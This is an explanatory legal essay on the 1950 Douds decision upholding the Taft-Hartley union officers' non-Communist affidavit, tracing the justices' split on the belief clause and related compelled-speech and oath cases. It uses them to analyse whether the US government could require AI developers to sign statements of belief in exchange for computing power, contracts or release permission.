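# Can the US government make AI developers sign statements of belief? The Douds case and conditions on contracts, computing power and release

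## The 1947 union affidavit and the statements asked of AI developers

In *American Communications Association v. Douds* (1950), the US Supreme Court upheld a 1947 law that barred a union from using the federal labour board unless its officers signed sworn statements that they were not Communists and did not believe in the violent overthrow of the government. Two unions, the American Communications Association and the United Steelworkers, had argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

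The case bears on artificial intelligence because the US government controls things that AI developers want and can ask for a signed statement in return. An attestation is a signed statement, sworn or not, that someone must give to obtain something from the government. (In contracts and grants it is usually called a "certification"; a sworn statement is an affidavit.) In a belief attestation, the signer declares what they believe to be true or right, while in a commitment attestation, the signer promises to do or not do something.

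### What the labour board does for a union

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is the federal agency that oversees dealings between private employers and unions. By its own account, its two main functions are to hold secret ballots in which employees decide whether they want a union to represent them, and which one, and to prevent and remedy unlawful acts by employers or unions, which the law calls unfair labour practices. The Board can act in either kind of case only after someone files a petition or a charge. The 1947 law relied on this requirement by making the Board ignore certain unions' filings.

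Suppose the employees of a telegraph office want a union. The union petitions for an election, the Board decides which employees form the voting group, and they vote. If a majority chooses the union, the Board certifies it, which is an official finding, not a signed statement. The union is then the exclusive bargaining agent for everyone in the group, including those who voted against it, and the employer must negotiate with it. If the employer refuses, the union can file a charge. Staff investigate, and a charge with merit can lead to a formal complaint, a hearing and an order that a federal appeals court can enforce. But according to the NLRB's *What We Do*, the parties settle more than 90% of cases with merit.

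A union can sign up members, strike and persuade an employer to sign a contract without the Board's help, but many unions still went to the Board. In the year to June 1948, the Board held 3,319 representation elections and unions won 2,372 of them, according to the *Thirteenth Annual Report of the National Labor Relations Board* (1949).

### What each officer had to swear

Congress passed the Labor Management Relations Act, usually called the Taft-Hartley Act, over President Truman's veto in June 1947. According to the NLRB, Truman had called the bill "dangerous" and "unworkable". Congressional committees had heard testimony that Communist union leaders called strikes on party orders. They examined in most detail a 1941 strike at the Allis-Chalmers plant in Milwaukee, which was producing materials for national defence.

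Congress responded with Section 9(h) of the Act, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted near the start of *American Communications Assn. v. Douds* (1950). The section barred the Board from investigating a union's claim to represent employees, considering its petition for a union shop (a contract under which employees must join the union), or issuing a complaint on its charge against an employer. The bar applied unless every officer of the union, and of any national or international union to which it belonged, had filed an affidavit within the previous twelve months.

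The affidavit had these parts:

- **Party.** The officer was not a member of the Communist Party "or affiliated with such party".
- **Organisations.** He did not belong to or support any organisation that believed in or taught the overthrow of the US government "by force or by any illegal or unconstitutional methods".
- **Belief.** He did not himself believe in such an overthrow.

A membership card or donation record could show that an officer had lied about the party or about an organisation, but the belief clause was not tied to evidence of this kind. An officer who had joined no group and taken no action could still be unable to sign it honestly, and the words "illegal or unconstitutional" covered much more than violence.

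The whole affidavit was in the present tense. An officer who had left the party a week earlier could sign it truthfully, and he made no promise about the future, though he had to sign again within the year if his union wanted to keep using the Board. The affidavit therefore combined a belief attestation with statements of fact about membership and support, but it contained no commitment attestation.

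Knowingly swearing a false affidavit was a federal crime. The NLRB did not check whether the affidavits were true. It told people who suspected fraud to take the matter to the Department of Justice, according to its report for 1948.

### What happened to unions that did not file

An officer who refused to sign committed no offence, and the Act did not remove him from his post, but his union could not bring cases before the National Labor Relations Board.

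When the Act took effect on 22 August 1947, no union had complied, and the Board's work on elections stopped. Three days later the Office Employes International Union (1947) filed affidavits for all its international officers. According to its own newspaper, it was the first international union to do so. The Board waited some weeks for others to file, then dismissed the petitions of those that had not. It also refused to certify non-filing unions that had already won their elections, and kept non-filing unions off the ballot when a rival union or an employer asked for the vote.

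The Board made one exception. When employees petitioned to remove a union that had not filed the affidavit, the Board put the union on the ballot, because otherwise its failure to file would have protected it from removal. The union could lose its standing in the election, but it gained none by winning, because the Board then certified only the vote count.

The steelworkers' case shows how the bar on complaints worked. The Board found that the Inland Steel Company had broken the law by refusing to bargain over pensions, and ordered it to bargain, but postponed the order until the union complied with section 9(h). The employees therefore had to wait for a remedy until their union's officers signed the affidavits.

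A union that did not file the affidavit could lose more than the Board's help. Before Congress created the Board in 1935, a union was free to agree a union shop with a willing employer. The 1947 Act took that freedom away from unions that had not filed. If the Board certified a rival, the Act also prohibited certain strikes and boycotts by the union that had not filed, which no federal labour statute had done before 1935. The Court's reasoning relies heavily on these details, because they make it hard to describe section 9(h) as merely withdrawing a public service.

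Unions looked for ways around the affidavit. The NLRB turned away an individual who sought a place in an election as a front for a union that had not filed, and it dismissed a petition from an international union acting for a local that had not filed either. It was lenient on other points, and would not ask whether a union had abolished an office to spare its holder from signing. A majority of its members also decided that a local union kept its rights even though the officers of the American Federation of Labor, the federation above it, had not yet signed. One member dissented, arguing that Congress could hardly have been indifferent to Communists at the head of the whole labor movement.

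Congress repealed the affidavit provisions in 1959, as the NLRB's *1959 Landrum-Griffin Act* records. The constitutional problem outlived them.

### What the First Amendment covers

The First Amendment bars Congress from making any law "abridging the freedom of speech". Courts apply the same limit to the rest of the federal government and, through the Fourteenth Amendment, to states and cities. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains that, with few exceptions, the amendment does not bind private parties. A federal agency that requires an AI company to sign a statement of values therefore raises a First Amendment question, while a company that requires its staff to sign the same statement does not.

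The First Amendment protects speech, association for political or similar ends, and belief. Belief has the strongest protection, at least in principle. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote "Beliefs are inviolate" in the same opinion that upheld section 9(h).

The First Amendment also limits what the government may make people say. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), it held that a state could not punish a man for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his licence plate. The First Amendment Encyclopedia places the two rulings in the same line of cases. Lawyers call what these states required compelled speech. Requiring people to state a belief as their own, as a belief attestation does, is called compelled affirmation.

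The rule has exceptions. Justice Frank Murphy, who agreed with the result in *Barnette*, wrote of a right to stay silent "except in so far as essential operations of government may require" speech, in a passage that the National Constitution Center reprints. The Constitution requires federal officers to swear to support it. FindLaw's *Does the First Amendment Protect Against Compelled Speech?* says the Supreme Court has also allowed some laws that require businesses and professionals to disclose facts. The government therefore has a stronger legal case for requiring a developer to disclose how it tested a model than for requiring it to state what it thinks about AI.

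### Terms attached to benefits

The government can make signing a statement a condition of receiving a benefit, so it seldom needs to order anyone to sign. An unconstitutional condition is one that makes the recipient give up a constitutional right the government could not take away directly. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Unconstitutional Conditions Doctrine* traces the idea to the ban on penalising people for using their constitutional rights.

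In 2017, for example, the small city of Dickinson, Texas, offered grants to residents whose homes and businesses Hurricane Harvey had damaged. KPBS (2017) reported that by signing the application, the applicant verified that he or she "does not boycott Israel" and "will not boycott Israel during the term of this agreement". The first clause states a fact and the second is a commitment attestation. The city had added the wording to comply with a new state law, according to the Associated Press' *Texas city requires no Israel boycott for hurricane relief*. Dickinson did not have to give anyone a grant. But if the Constitution protects political boycotts, the city could not fine residents for joining one, and on that view it also could not make them renounce one to get a grant. The ACLU of Texas took that view in *Texas City Tells People No Hurricane Harvey Aid* and likened the form to the anti-Communist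 oaths of the McCarthy era.

The doctrine applies only if the signer gives up a constitutional right, and disputes about conditions often depend on whether the signer has. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld a similar pledge that Arkansas asks of its contractors, because it did not regard a refusal to buy goods as protected expression. If the court was right, the Dickinson form took away no constitutional right and the doctrine does not apply to it.

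The law on conditions is unclear even where the right itself is clear. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the Supreme Court has generally upheld terms that define what a public programme pays for and struck down terms that use the funding to control speech outside the programme. The two are hard enough to tell apart that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Funding and the First Amendment* describes the current doctrine as "confusing and even incoherent".

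### What an AI developer may need from the government

Public computing power is processor time that the government owns or pays for and allots to outside users. Training a large model takes a lot of it, often more than university groups and small firms can afford. People who receive time on publicly funded machines already make mild commitment attestations when they accept the terms of use and, typically, promise to run only the project they were given time for. A form on which applicants had to affirm that advanced AI endangers humanity, or that it does not, is hypothetical.

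The government also buys AI. Federal contracts already require many certifications, and a July 2025 executive order on "woke" AI directs agencies to add terms requiring the language models they buy to meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A seller that signs such a contract makes a commitment about its product. A hypothetical contract that required the seller's executives to swear that they personally believed in those standards would be a belief attestation.

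No federal law yet requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, though bills in Congress would. The closest proposal to an attestation requirement was California's SB 1047, which would have made a senior officer of the company sign statements that the company was complying with the bill's safety rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill would not have made release depend on a state permit. A government permit available only to developers who sign a statement of belief is also hypothetical.

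A developer that cannot get public computing power can still buy processor time from a private supplier if it has the money, and one that loses a federal contract can sell to someone else. But a developer that needs permission to release a model cannot lawfully release it without that permission. In older legal language, the government withholds a privilege in the first two cases, meaning a benefit it need not have given, and refuses a licence in the third, meaning a permission without which the activity is forbidden. The Court in *Douds* put the union affidavit somewhere between withholding a privilege and refusing a licence. Does it matter whether the government withholds a benefit or forbids an activity, and whether the developer signs a promise to test its model or a declaration of what it believes?

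## What Douds said about privileges and licences

In *Douds*, the Board said that section 9(h) only withdrew a benefit, while the unions said that it in effect barred people from a job because of their politics. Either description would have won the case for the side that offered it, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both and upheld the section on other grounds.

### How each side described the law

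The American Communications Association (ACA) had represented telegraph workers at Press Wireless since 1944. In June 1948 a rival union asked the Board for an election there. ACA's officers had not signed the affidavits, so Charles Douds, the Board's regional director in New York, left ACA off the ballot. The workers could vote for the rival or for no union. Of the 114 eligible workers, 95 voted and 79 chose the rival, which the Board then certified. ACA said the workers had chosen the only union on the ballot because they feared having none.

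The unions argued that a union in this position might not survive, so it would have to replace any officer who would not sign. In their view, the law in effect barred such people from union office, which violated the officers' freedom to hold political views and join political groups, and the union's freedom to choose its own leaders. The unions relied on *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926), in which the Court had refused to let California make a private haulier accept the duties of a public carrier as a condition of using the roads. The haulier could in theory stay off the roads, but the Court did not regard that as a real choice.

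The Board answered that a union which did not file lost only the "privilege" of using the Board's facilities. Chief Justice Vinson took this argument to mean that section 9(h) raised no First Amendment problem. But in writing, the Board's lawyers had denied claiming that Congress could withdraw access at will, and had accepted that a condition would be invalid if it had nothing to do with a legitimate aim of Congress. They mainly argued that section 9(h) was an inducement, not a command. They compared it to the federal tax credit in *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis* (1937), which the Court had upheld although its purpose was to persuade states to set up unemployment insurance.

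They could also rely on a brief order from June 1948, in which the Court had upheld the neighbouring rules that closed the Board to unions that did not file financial reports and information about how they were run. A union that did not file these lost the same access to the Board as a union whose officers did not sign affidavits. If that loss was lawful under the filing rules, the unions could not object to the affidavit rule because of the loss alone. They had to show that what the officers were asked to swear made the rule unlawful.

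### More than a gift

Vinson wrote that neither side had stated the problem with complete accuracy. In practice, he said, section 9(h) lay "somewhere between" the mere withdrawal of a privilege that the government had given for nothing and a licensing law that prohibited non-signers from holding union office.

His reason for refusing to call access a mere privilege, given in a footnote, rests on comparing a union that had not filed with the same union as it would have been if Congress had never created the Board. Lawyers call such a starting point a baseline, meaning the position a person is taken to be entitled to. A court uses it to judge whether a refusal is a penalty or just the absence of a gift. Being refused a gift leaves someone at the baseline, but a union that had not filed was below it, because it had lost the freedom to agree to a union shop and, if the Board certified a rival,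 the freedom to call certain strikes.

The Board's lawyers correctly argued that the new ban on striking against a certified rival applied to every union, whether or not its officers had signed, and took effect only after a majority of the voting employees had chosen the rival. But their argument left out that a union whose officers had signed could run against the rival and win. The law kept ACA off the ballot, so its supporters at Press Wireless could protect it only by voting to have no certified union, and just 16 people did.

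The steelworkers' case shows what access to the Board meant in practice. The Board issued its pension order against Inland Steel on 12 April 1948, according to the partial dissent of Judge Major, who sat on the appeals court that reviewed it. The order was conditional on the union's officers signing. On 14 May 1948 the Steelworkers asked for an order without that condition, and did not get one. The Board had explained why it would postpone such an order until the officers signed in an earlier case, quoted in the *Memorandum for the National Labor Relations Board*, where it gave the union 30 days to comply. It could not believe that Congress wanted "the full force of Government" used to make an employer bargain with a union that the Board could not certify.

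The Supreme Court later declined to hear Inland's appeal on pensions, so the finding that the company had broken the law stood. The missing signatures kept the order from taking effect. When it refused to bargain, the company had argued only that the law did not require it to bargain over pensions, and had never given the affidavits as its reason.

By the footnote's baseline, however, the Steelworkers had lost only a benefit that the law had given them. The employer's duty to bargain came from the 1935 Act, and without that Act there would have been no order to postpone. Vinson did not list the postponed order among the burdens in his footnote. It is better evidence for his separate point that a union might find it hard to stay effective if its officers did not sign. Workers choosing between unions would notice that those that had filed could get such orders enforced.

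The footnote gives a way to judge an attestation that the government asks an AI developer to sign. Suppose a university laboratory refuses to sign and so gets no time on a public supercomputer. If it can still buy processor time wherever it could before, it is in the same position as if the government had never built the machine. The laboratory would be closer to ACA's position if the programme also restricted what non-signers could buy, or gave signers legal powers over them.

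### Less than a licence

Section 9(h) fell short of a licensing law because officers who refused to sign could stay in their posts. A union with enough members and discipline could keep them, ignore the Board and bargain on its own strength, as the United Mine Workers, the Steelworkers and the United Electrical Workers all did at first. The electrical workers' officers reported that average membership in the year to July 1948 was the highest ever, and 6% above the year before. The Board's lawyers used that figure to show that a union could manage without the Board.

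Someone who needs a licence has no such option. A doctor who practises without one breaks the law, even if patients are willing to see them.

But the electrical workers were a large union, and ACA's experience at Press Wireless was very different. Vinson acknowledged that how hard it was to manage without the Board depended on the industry and on the union's strength and discipline, but he did not try to measure the pressure. Later in the opinion he conceded that union officers "often have little choice but to renounce Communism or give up their offices", which was close to the unions' own argument. For a weak union in a contested workplace, section 9(h) may have worked much like a ban.

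### What the passage decided, and how many justices joined it

In *Douds*, the Board argued, roughly, that the government should win because access to the Board was a privilege. Vinson rejected that argument on the sixth page of his opinion, though accepting it would have decided the case. He ruled for the Board on other grounds, which took him another 25 pages to explain.

He made the point again when discussing *United Public Workers v. Mitchell* (1947), in which the Court had let Congress ban federal employees from taking an active part in party politics. He noted that the decision did not rest on the idea that a government job is a privilege the government can give or withhold at will. Congress could not, for example, refuse federal jobs to Republicans.

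Justice Felix Frankfurter put it more bluntly, writing that Congress may decline to provide a facility, but if it does provide one, it cannot attach whatever conditions it pleases or "exact surrender of freedoms unrelated to the purpose of the facilities". He thought the affidavit about party membership passed this test, because Congress had set up the Board to promote industrial peace and could reasonably see Communist officers as a threat to that peace. The Court in *Douds* had already declined to rely on the privilege theory, and later decisions went further in rejecting it.

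The passage about privileges and licences is in Part II of Vinson's opinion. It counts as the Court's opinion because four of the six justices who took part, out of nine on the Court, supported it. Stanley Reed and Harold Burton joined Vinson's whole opinion, and Frankfurter joined all of it except Part VII, which deals with vagueness and bills of attainder.

Of the other two, Hugo Black dissented. Robert Jackson voted to uphold the party clause but wrote his own opinion, in which he said that Congress "withdraws the privileges it has conferred" when a union knowingly chooses Communist officers. There is more of the privilege theory in his opinion than in Vinson's.

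A plurality opinion has more votes than any other on the winning side but fewer than a majority of the judges taking part. Vinson's treatment of the belief clause was a plurality opinion, because Frankfurter qualified his support and the six justices split evenly on that clause. Part VII was also a plurality opinion, but the passage about privileges and licences was not.

### Political strikes and the evidence for them

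After placing section 9(h) between the two extremes, Vinson still had to decide whether Congress could lawfully put this much pressure on unions to reject leaders because of their party and beliefs.

Vinson first considered whether Congress had the power to act. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Congress had justified the 1935 Act by arguing that unequal bargaining power led to strikes, which stopped goods from moving. In 1947 it added a finding that some union practices also stopped goods from moving. Vinson concluded that Congress could try to prevent political strikes, which union leaders call to serve a party or a foreign government rather than to win better terms for their members.

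Black objected that no earlier case had treated the power to regulate trade as a power over beliefs, and that the whole purpose of the First Amendment was to limit powers that Congress already had. This is a good argument against the view that the commerce power settles the matter, but Vinson did not hold that view. He said the case would end there if only the loss of a position were at stake, and that it did not end there because Congress had also discouraged lawful political activity.

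Vinson then had to connect the strikes with the people who could not sign. He compared section 9(h) to a banking law of 1933 that barred partners and employees of firms that underwrite securities from serving as directors of national banks. Congress could bar them because their position gave them a temptation to misuse the bank, without proving that each of them would do so. Vinson thought that party ties could create a temptation in the same way. Jackson added a comparison from labour law. Congress could already break up unions that employers controlled, and he could not see why it had less power against control by the Communist Party.

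The banking comparison shows that Congress may act on a likelihood, but not that it may single people out by their politics when it does so, because nobody has a First Amendment right to underwrite securities. Vinson supported that further step by citing, among other cases, *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), which had upheld a wartime curfew on people of Japanese ancestry. He reasoned that if ancestry could sometimes justify a prediction about conduct, so could a person's choice to join a party. That precedent is now poorly regarded, and relying on it weakens his argument.

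The evidence about strikes came from congressional hearings. The main witness on Allis-Chalmers was Louis Budenz, a former managing editor of the Communist *Daily Worker*. He testified that party leaders had ordered the 1941 strike to obstruct American aid to Britain, while the Soviet Union still had a pact with Nazi Germany. A vice-president of the company said the strike lasted 76 days and held up power units for a plant that would make explosive powder. One congressman told the House that the Milwaukee courts had found more than 2,000 fraudulent strike ballots. The committee also heard from leaders of the local and international unions.

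If Budenz was right, this was clearly a political strike, and a harmful one. But it is much weaker evidence of what every Communist union officer would do after 1947. Congress had also heard that Communist officers were sometimes good at ordinary union work, although the company's vice-president called this a way of deluding the members.

Vinson asked whether Congress could reasonably have believed the evidence, not whether the evidence was true. He said the Court could not assess each item, and that it was enough that Congress had "a great mass of material" pointing one way. Black thought this standard was far too easy to meet. By the same reasoning, he wrote, Congress could bar members of any small party from office in unions or companies once a witness had testified that some of them had stirred up industrial strife.

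Vinson did not discuss a practical objection that President Truman had raised in his veto message. Truman said that he shared the aim of helping unions remove Communist officers, but that this method would cause strikes. A union that could not take an employer's unlawful conduct to the Board would have to strike over it instead.

### Why the Court did not require a clear and present danger

The unions argued that the government could restrict political freedom only to prevent a "clear and present danger", a test that the Court had used since *Schenck v. United States* (1919) to decide when the government could punish speech. ACA said that joining the party or expressing the belief had to pose that danger, while the Steelworkers said that the strikes had to endanger national security or threaten widespread unrest.

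The Board also changed its position. Judge Simon Rifkind, who dissented when the trial court dismissed ACA's suit, noted that the Board had disclaimed any clear and present danger. Before the Supreme Court, the Board's lawyers argued that the clear and present danger test did not apply, but that section 9(h) would pass it anyway.

Vinson refused to apply the test mechanically and considered its purpose. Justices Holmes and Brandeis had developed it for speech that might persuade people to do harm. Under their test, the government must allow such speech as long as there is time to answer it with better arguments. But a union leader can call a strike on party orders without first converting anyone to communism, so there may be no argument to answer. Vinson therefore regarded section 9(h) as a measure against harmful conduct by people who "may be identified by their political affiliations and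 beliefs".

Vinson was right that calling a strike is different from making a speech, but section 9(h) did not regulate strikes. Congress had never made political strikes illegal, as Jackson pointed out, and an officer who had never called one still had to sign. The section applied to people because of their politics, on the theory that their politics predicted what they would do. The government could defend requiring AI developers to sign statements of belief in the same way, by saying that it cared only about reckless releases and that certain opinions predicted them. If a court accepted this reasoning, the outcome would depend almost entirely on how strictly the court examined the prediction.

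### How the Court weighed the burden

Vinson weighed the two sides against each other instead of applying the danger test. He said this was the right method when the government regulates conduct for the sake of public order and the regulation causes an "indirect, conditional, partial abridgment of speech".

In the government's favor, Chief Justice Vinson weighed the harm that political strikes do to commerce and the special position of unions. Because a certified union bargains for the whole group, individual workers lose some freedom to make their own terms. The union's power came partly from "Government's thumb on the scales", so the public had a strong interest in its honest use.

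He weighed this against a burden that he considered small. The section affected only a "relative handful" of people. They could still speak, belong to the party and believe what they liked, and they risked only a union post. He contrasted this with the compulsory flag salute in *Barnette*, where the state wanted uniformity of belief for its own sake and punished both children who refused and their parents.

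The middle position between privilege and licence affected the result in three ways. The Court had to weigh section 9(h)'s effect on political freedom because the section did more than withdraw a privilege. Vinson could call that effect partial because the section stopped short of forbidding anyone to hold office. He could also give extra weight to the government's reasons for controlling who held the union's power, because the government had helped to create that power.

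The unions proposed the narrower remedy of outlawing political strikes and punishing those who call them. Vinson answered that Congress could go further because the damage would be done before any punishment, such strikes would be hard to detect, and a party could call many of them at once in a crisis. He concluded that the First Amendment lets a man believe what he will but does not require that he be allowed to be "the keeper of the arsenal".

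These difficulties with punishing people afterwards are real, but they do not show that the affidavit would work any better. A leader disciplined enough to call a strike on secret party orders might also lie under oath, and the Board did not check whether the affidavits were true.

Vinson's account of the burden is also open to challenge. He counted the officers who might lose their posts, but not the employees whose union lost its place on the ballot or who had to wait for a remedy. One officer's refusal to sign could put all of these employees in that position. Black replied that the First Amendment protects "each member of the smallest and most unorthodox minority", so the small number of people affected did not justify the law. He also thought Vinson's reasoning would allow Congress to bar Communists from ordinary union membership, and eventually from any job.

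Vinson answered that judges would stop Congress from going too far. He said they would reject, for example, a rule making members of certain parties or religions wear armbands, an indirect burden he thought as coercive as a fine. But he gave no general rule for telling an acceptable burden from an unacceptable one. Frankfurter's requirement that the condition relate to the purpose of the facility is easier to apply, although it also depends on how closely a court examines the connection.

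### Whether the law was a bill of attainder

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people or an easily identified group without a trial. The unions cited two 1867 cases, *Cummings v. Missouri* and *Ex parte Garland*, in which the Court struck down oaths that kept former supporters of the Confederacy out of certain professions. They also cited *United States v. Lovett* (1946), which concerned a law that cut off the pay of three named government employees whom Congress considered disloyal.

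Vinson said that the people in those cases were being punished for what they had already done, and nothing they did afterwards could help them. Section 9(h), by contrast, was meant to prevent future strikes, and a Communist officer could leave the party and sign.

This argument had less support than the rest of the opinion. Frankfurter did not join Part VII, though his stated objections to the affidavit concerned its breadth and uncertainty, not attainder. The argument also did not last. In 1959 Congress replaced the affidavit with a law that made it a crime for a Communist Party member to serve as a union officer, and in *United States v. Brown* (1965) the Court struck that law down as a bill of attainder. It held that a law can be a punishment even if its purpose is to prevent future harm.

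This argument was also in tension with the one about free speech. Vinson relied on an officer being able to escape the consequences of section 9(h) by leaving his party, but in the unions' view, the First Amendment forbade pressuring officers to do so.

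## Beliefs, memberships, promises and facts

The section 9(h) affidavit covered union officers' party, organisations and beliefs. A majority in *Douds* upheld the party clause. The belief clause survived only because the justices tied on it, and no majority of the Supreme Court ever upheld it.

### The votes on each clause

Six of the nine justices took part in *Douds*. Of the other three, William Douglas had missed the oral argument, Tom Clark had been Attorney General while the Justice Department worked on the case, and Sherman Minton had ruled on the Steelworkers' case as an appeals judge.

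Vinson, Reed and Burton voted to uphold the whole affidavit, while Frankfurter, Jackson and Black each rejected the belief clause. When the Supreme Court splits evenly, the lower court's judgment stands, but the tie sets no precedent. Both lower courts had upheld section 9(h) in full, so officers still had to swear to the belief clause.

The United Steelworkers of America's *Petition for Rehearing* asked the Court to hear the case again with Douglas taking part. It counted the votes as 5–1 for the clause on party membership, 4–2 for the clause on affiliation with the party, and 3–3 on the rest, which covered belief and support for revolutionary organisations. The opinions support the 5–1 count and the tie on belief, but the 4–2 count is a guess about Frankfurter. He had called the scope of "affiliated" dubious in a footnote, and the petition inferred that he "evidently" thought that clause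 invalid. The petition also simplified Jackson's view of the organisations clause. He thought Congress could ask about membership of a group that resembled the Communist Party, but that this clause might also cover a mere discussion group.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Osman v. Douds* (1950) followed a month later and concerned the same affidavit. Douglas and Minton both took part this time, on opposite sides, so the Court split 4–4 on the parts about belief and organisations. Only Black dissented on party membership and affiliation, which suggests the Steelworkers had misread Frankfurter. Douglas did not decide that point, because he thought the affidavit had to be valid or invalid as a whole.

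| Part of the affidavit | *Douds* (six justices) | *Osman* (eight justices) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party membership | Upheld 5–1 | Upheld; Black dissented, Douglas did not decide |
| Party affiliation | Upheld, 5–1 or 4–2 | Upheld; Black dissented, Douglas did not decide |
| Revolutionary organisations | 3–3 by the Steelworkers' count | 4–4 |
| Belief in overthrow | 3–3 | 4–4 |

If the Court had reheard the Steelworkers' case with Douglas but without Minton, it would have struck down the belief clause 4–3. Minton would probably have stayed out because he had already judged the case.

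The tie is easy to miss, partly because the official text of the case prints Vinson's discussion of belief under the heading "Opinion of the Court". The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Communications Association v. Douds* reports that the Court upheld the law and does not mention the tie. But a government lawyer who cites *Douds* in defence of a belief attestation relies on the views of three justices, or four with Minton.

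### Vinson's argument for asking about beliefs

Vinson first narrowed the clause to people who held violent overthrow of the government "as an objective, not merely a prophecy". He did so because the clause, taken very literally, covered anyone who might favour overthrow under any conceivable circumstances, and he accepted that a clause this broad would raise further constitutional questions. On his reading, an officer could sign if he expected a revolution and dreaded it, but not if he wanted one, even if he thought it was a long way off.

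This makes the plurality's reasoning hard to extend to opinions about AI risk. Someone who thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction is making a prophecy, in Vinson's sense, and usually hopes to be wrong. The government would need some other reason to think that this opinion, or the opposite one, shows what a developer intends to do.

Vinson allowed Congress to ask about objectives because beliefs are "springs to action". He had already accepted that Congress could treat party membership as a sign that a union officer might call political strikes, and he thought a desire to overthrow the government was a similar sign. He argued against an absolute rule by imagining a law that barred people from the President's Secret Service guard unless they swore that they did not believe in assassinating the President. Surely Congress could pass that law, he reasoned, so the answer must depend on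 the circumstances, including how much power the person holds and what they lose by refusing. For example, it matters more what a general with half a million men believes about overthrowing the government than what a village constable believes.

He also had a precedent in *In re Summers* (1945), in which the Court had let a state refuse to admit a pacifist to the bar. The state's judges had found that the man could not honestly swear to uphold a constitution that required militia service in wartime. The pacifist's belief conflicted with a particular legal duty, whereas a union officer's belief in revolution did not prevent him from performing any duty he had.

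The Secret Service example is a good argument that the government need not always ignore what people believe, but it does little to defend the affidavit. Vinson himself said that relying on an oath to choose the President's guards would be absurd, and that the real screening "probes far deeper". Deeper screening is needed because an assassin would simply sign an oath, but Section 9(h) had none.

### Why three justices rejected the clause

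Frankfurter objected mainly to the drafting. An officer had to swear that he did not believe in overthrow by any "illegal or unconstitutional methods", yet the Supreme Court often decided what was constitutional by a single vote. The clause was hardest on people who took oaths seriously, because they might refuse to sign if they could not tell whether it covered opinions they were entitled to keep private.

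Frankfurter left open the possibility that the government could ask about beliefs. He called a person's thoughts a "citadel", which the state could enter, "if at all", only with a precisely worded question. He wanted to read the clause as covering only "active belief, as a matter of present policy" in overthrow by force, which is close to Vinson's reading, but he thought Congress's wording did not allow it. His objection is especially strong because officers had to swear to that wording, and from 1947 until the 1950 decision they could not know that the clause did not cover prophecies.

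Jackson would have rejected a precise clause too. Courts often consider what someone was thinking, he wrote, but only to judge an act, for example to decide whether a killing was deliberate. He knew of no situation in which a citizen lost a legal right because of a state of mind alone. Even treason, as the Constitution defines it, requires an overt act. He also pointed out that the belief in question had a respectable American history. The Declaration of Independence asserts a right to abolish a destructive government, and Lincoln spoke in his first inaugural address of a "revolutionary right to dismember or overthrow it". Jackson asked whether Americans were free to think about this question only if they reached the opposite conclusion to Jefferson's.

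He also complained that the oath made people "form and express a conviction on an abstract proposition" that many good citizens had considered too academic to bother about. The complaint applies closely to AI, because many people who build AI systems may have no settled view on whether these systems could end human life. A form that asked them would require them to adopt a view or pretend to have one.

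Vinson replied to Jackson that courts infer states of mind every day from what people say and do, and that a prosecutor would have to prove a false affidavit in the same way. He was right about prosecutions, because lying on an affidavit is an act, and an officer's letters or speeches could show that he had lied. But section 9(h) mostly worked without any trial. If an officer honestly refused to sign, his union could not use the Board, even though nobody had alleged that he had done anything.

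Black wrote that in 1558 the English Parliament required judges and people taking university degrees to swear an oath that no conscientious Catholic could take. Four years later it extended the oath to schoolmasters and lawyers, and in 1609 it barred Catholics convicted of missing Anglican services from working as physicians. The justification was that Catholics obeyed a foreign power, which was also part of the case against Communists. Yet most English Catholics stayed loyal to their Queen when Spain sent its Armada in 1588.

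The Armada tested a prediction very similar to Vinson's, and the prediction failed. One episode from the sixteenth century is not enough to establish how Communist union officers would have behaved, however, and Vinson needed only to show that Congress's prediction was reasonable. Black also gave a reason to doubt that such laws stay limited. Vinson had relied on judges to stop Congress from going too far. Black replied that this assumed the government could restrict beliefs whenever a majority of the justices found its reasons good enough.

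### Being made to affirm a belief

The U.S. Supreme Court case *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) concerned a requirement to affirm a belief, rather than to deny one as the union officers had to. In January 1942 West Virginia's board of education ordered all public school pupils to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. Jehovah's Witnesses regarded the flag as an image that the Bible forbids them to bow to, so their children refused. Schools expelled the children, and the state then treated them as unlawfully absent, so their parents risked a fine of up to $50 and 30 days in jail. The Witnesses had offered instead to pledge respect for the flag and obedience to all laws consistent with the Bible, but the board made no concession to them.

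The Court ruled six to three for the families. Jackson wrote for the majority that no official may "prescribe what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or any other matter of opinion. The ruling did not depend on the families' religion, so it also protects someone who objects on political or scientific grounds. Jackson added that the government would seem to need even more urgent reasons to make people affirm something than to silence them.

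He also noted that the board had not made clear whether it expected the pupils to change their minds or would accept words they did not believe. Black and Douglas wrote in a separate opinion, "Words uttered under coercion are proof of loyalty to nothing but self-interest." The same doubt would apply to a belief attestation for AI developers. A company that badly needs processor time has a strong reason to sign whatever the form says, so its signature would be weak evidence of what it believes.

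*Barnette* is strong authority against a law that orders developers to profess an opinion. It is less decisive when developers must profess the opinion only to receive a benefit. West Virginia had made the salute a condition of attending public school, but it also punished families whose children did not attend. The Court distinguished *Hamilton v. Regents* (1934), which let a state university require military training, partly on the ground that enrolment there was optional. Applying for public computing power is also optional, but the students in *Hamilton* had to take a course, not declare that they agreed with it.

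### What later oath cases allowed

The later oath most like the *Douds* belief clause came from Florida, which required public employees to swear "I do not believe in the overthrow" of the federal or state government by force or violence. The U.S. Supreme Court struck this clause down in *Connell v. Higginbotham* (1971), but on the narrow ground that Florida gave no hearing before dismissing people who refused to sign. The Court upheld another clause, in which employees swore to support the federal and state constitutions.

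In *Connell v. Higginbotham*, Thurgood Marshall wanted the U.S. Supreme Court to go further. In a separate opinion, which Douglas and William Brennan joined, he said a state's evidence about an applicant's beliefs did not matter, because "belief as such cannot be the predicate of governmental action". Potter Stewart would have asked the Florida courts what the clause meant, but thought it invalid if it covered a teacher's philosophical or political beliefs.

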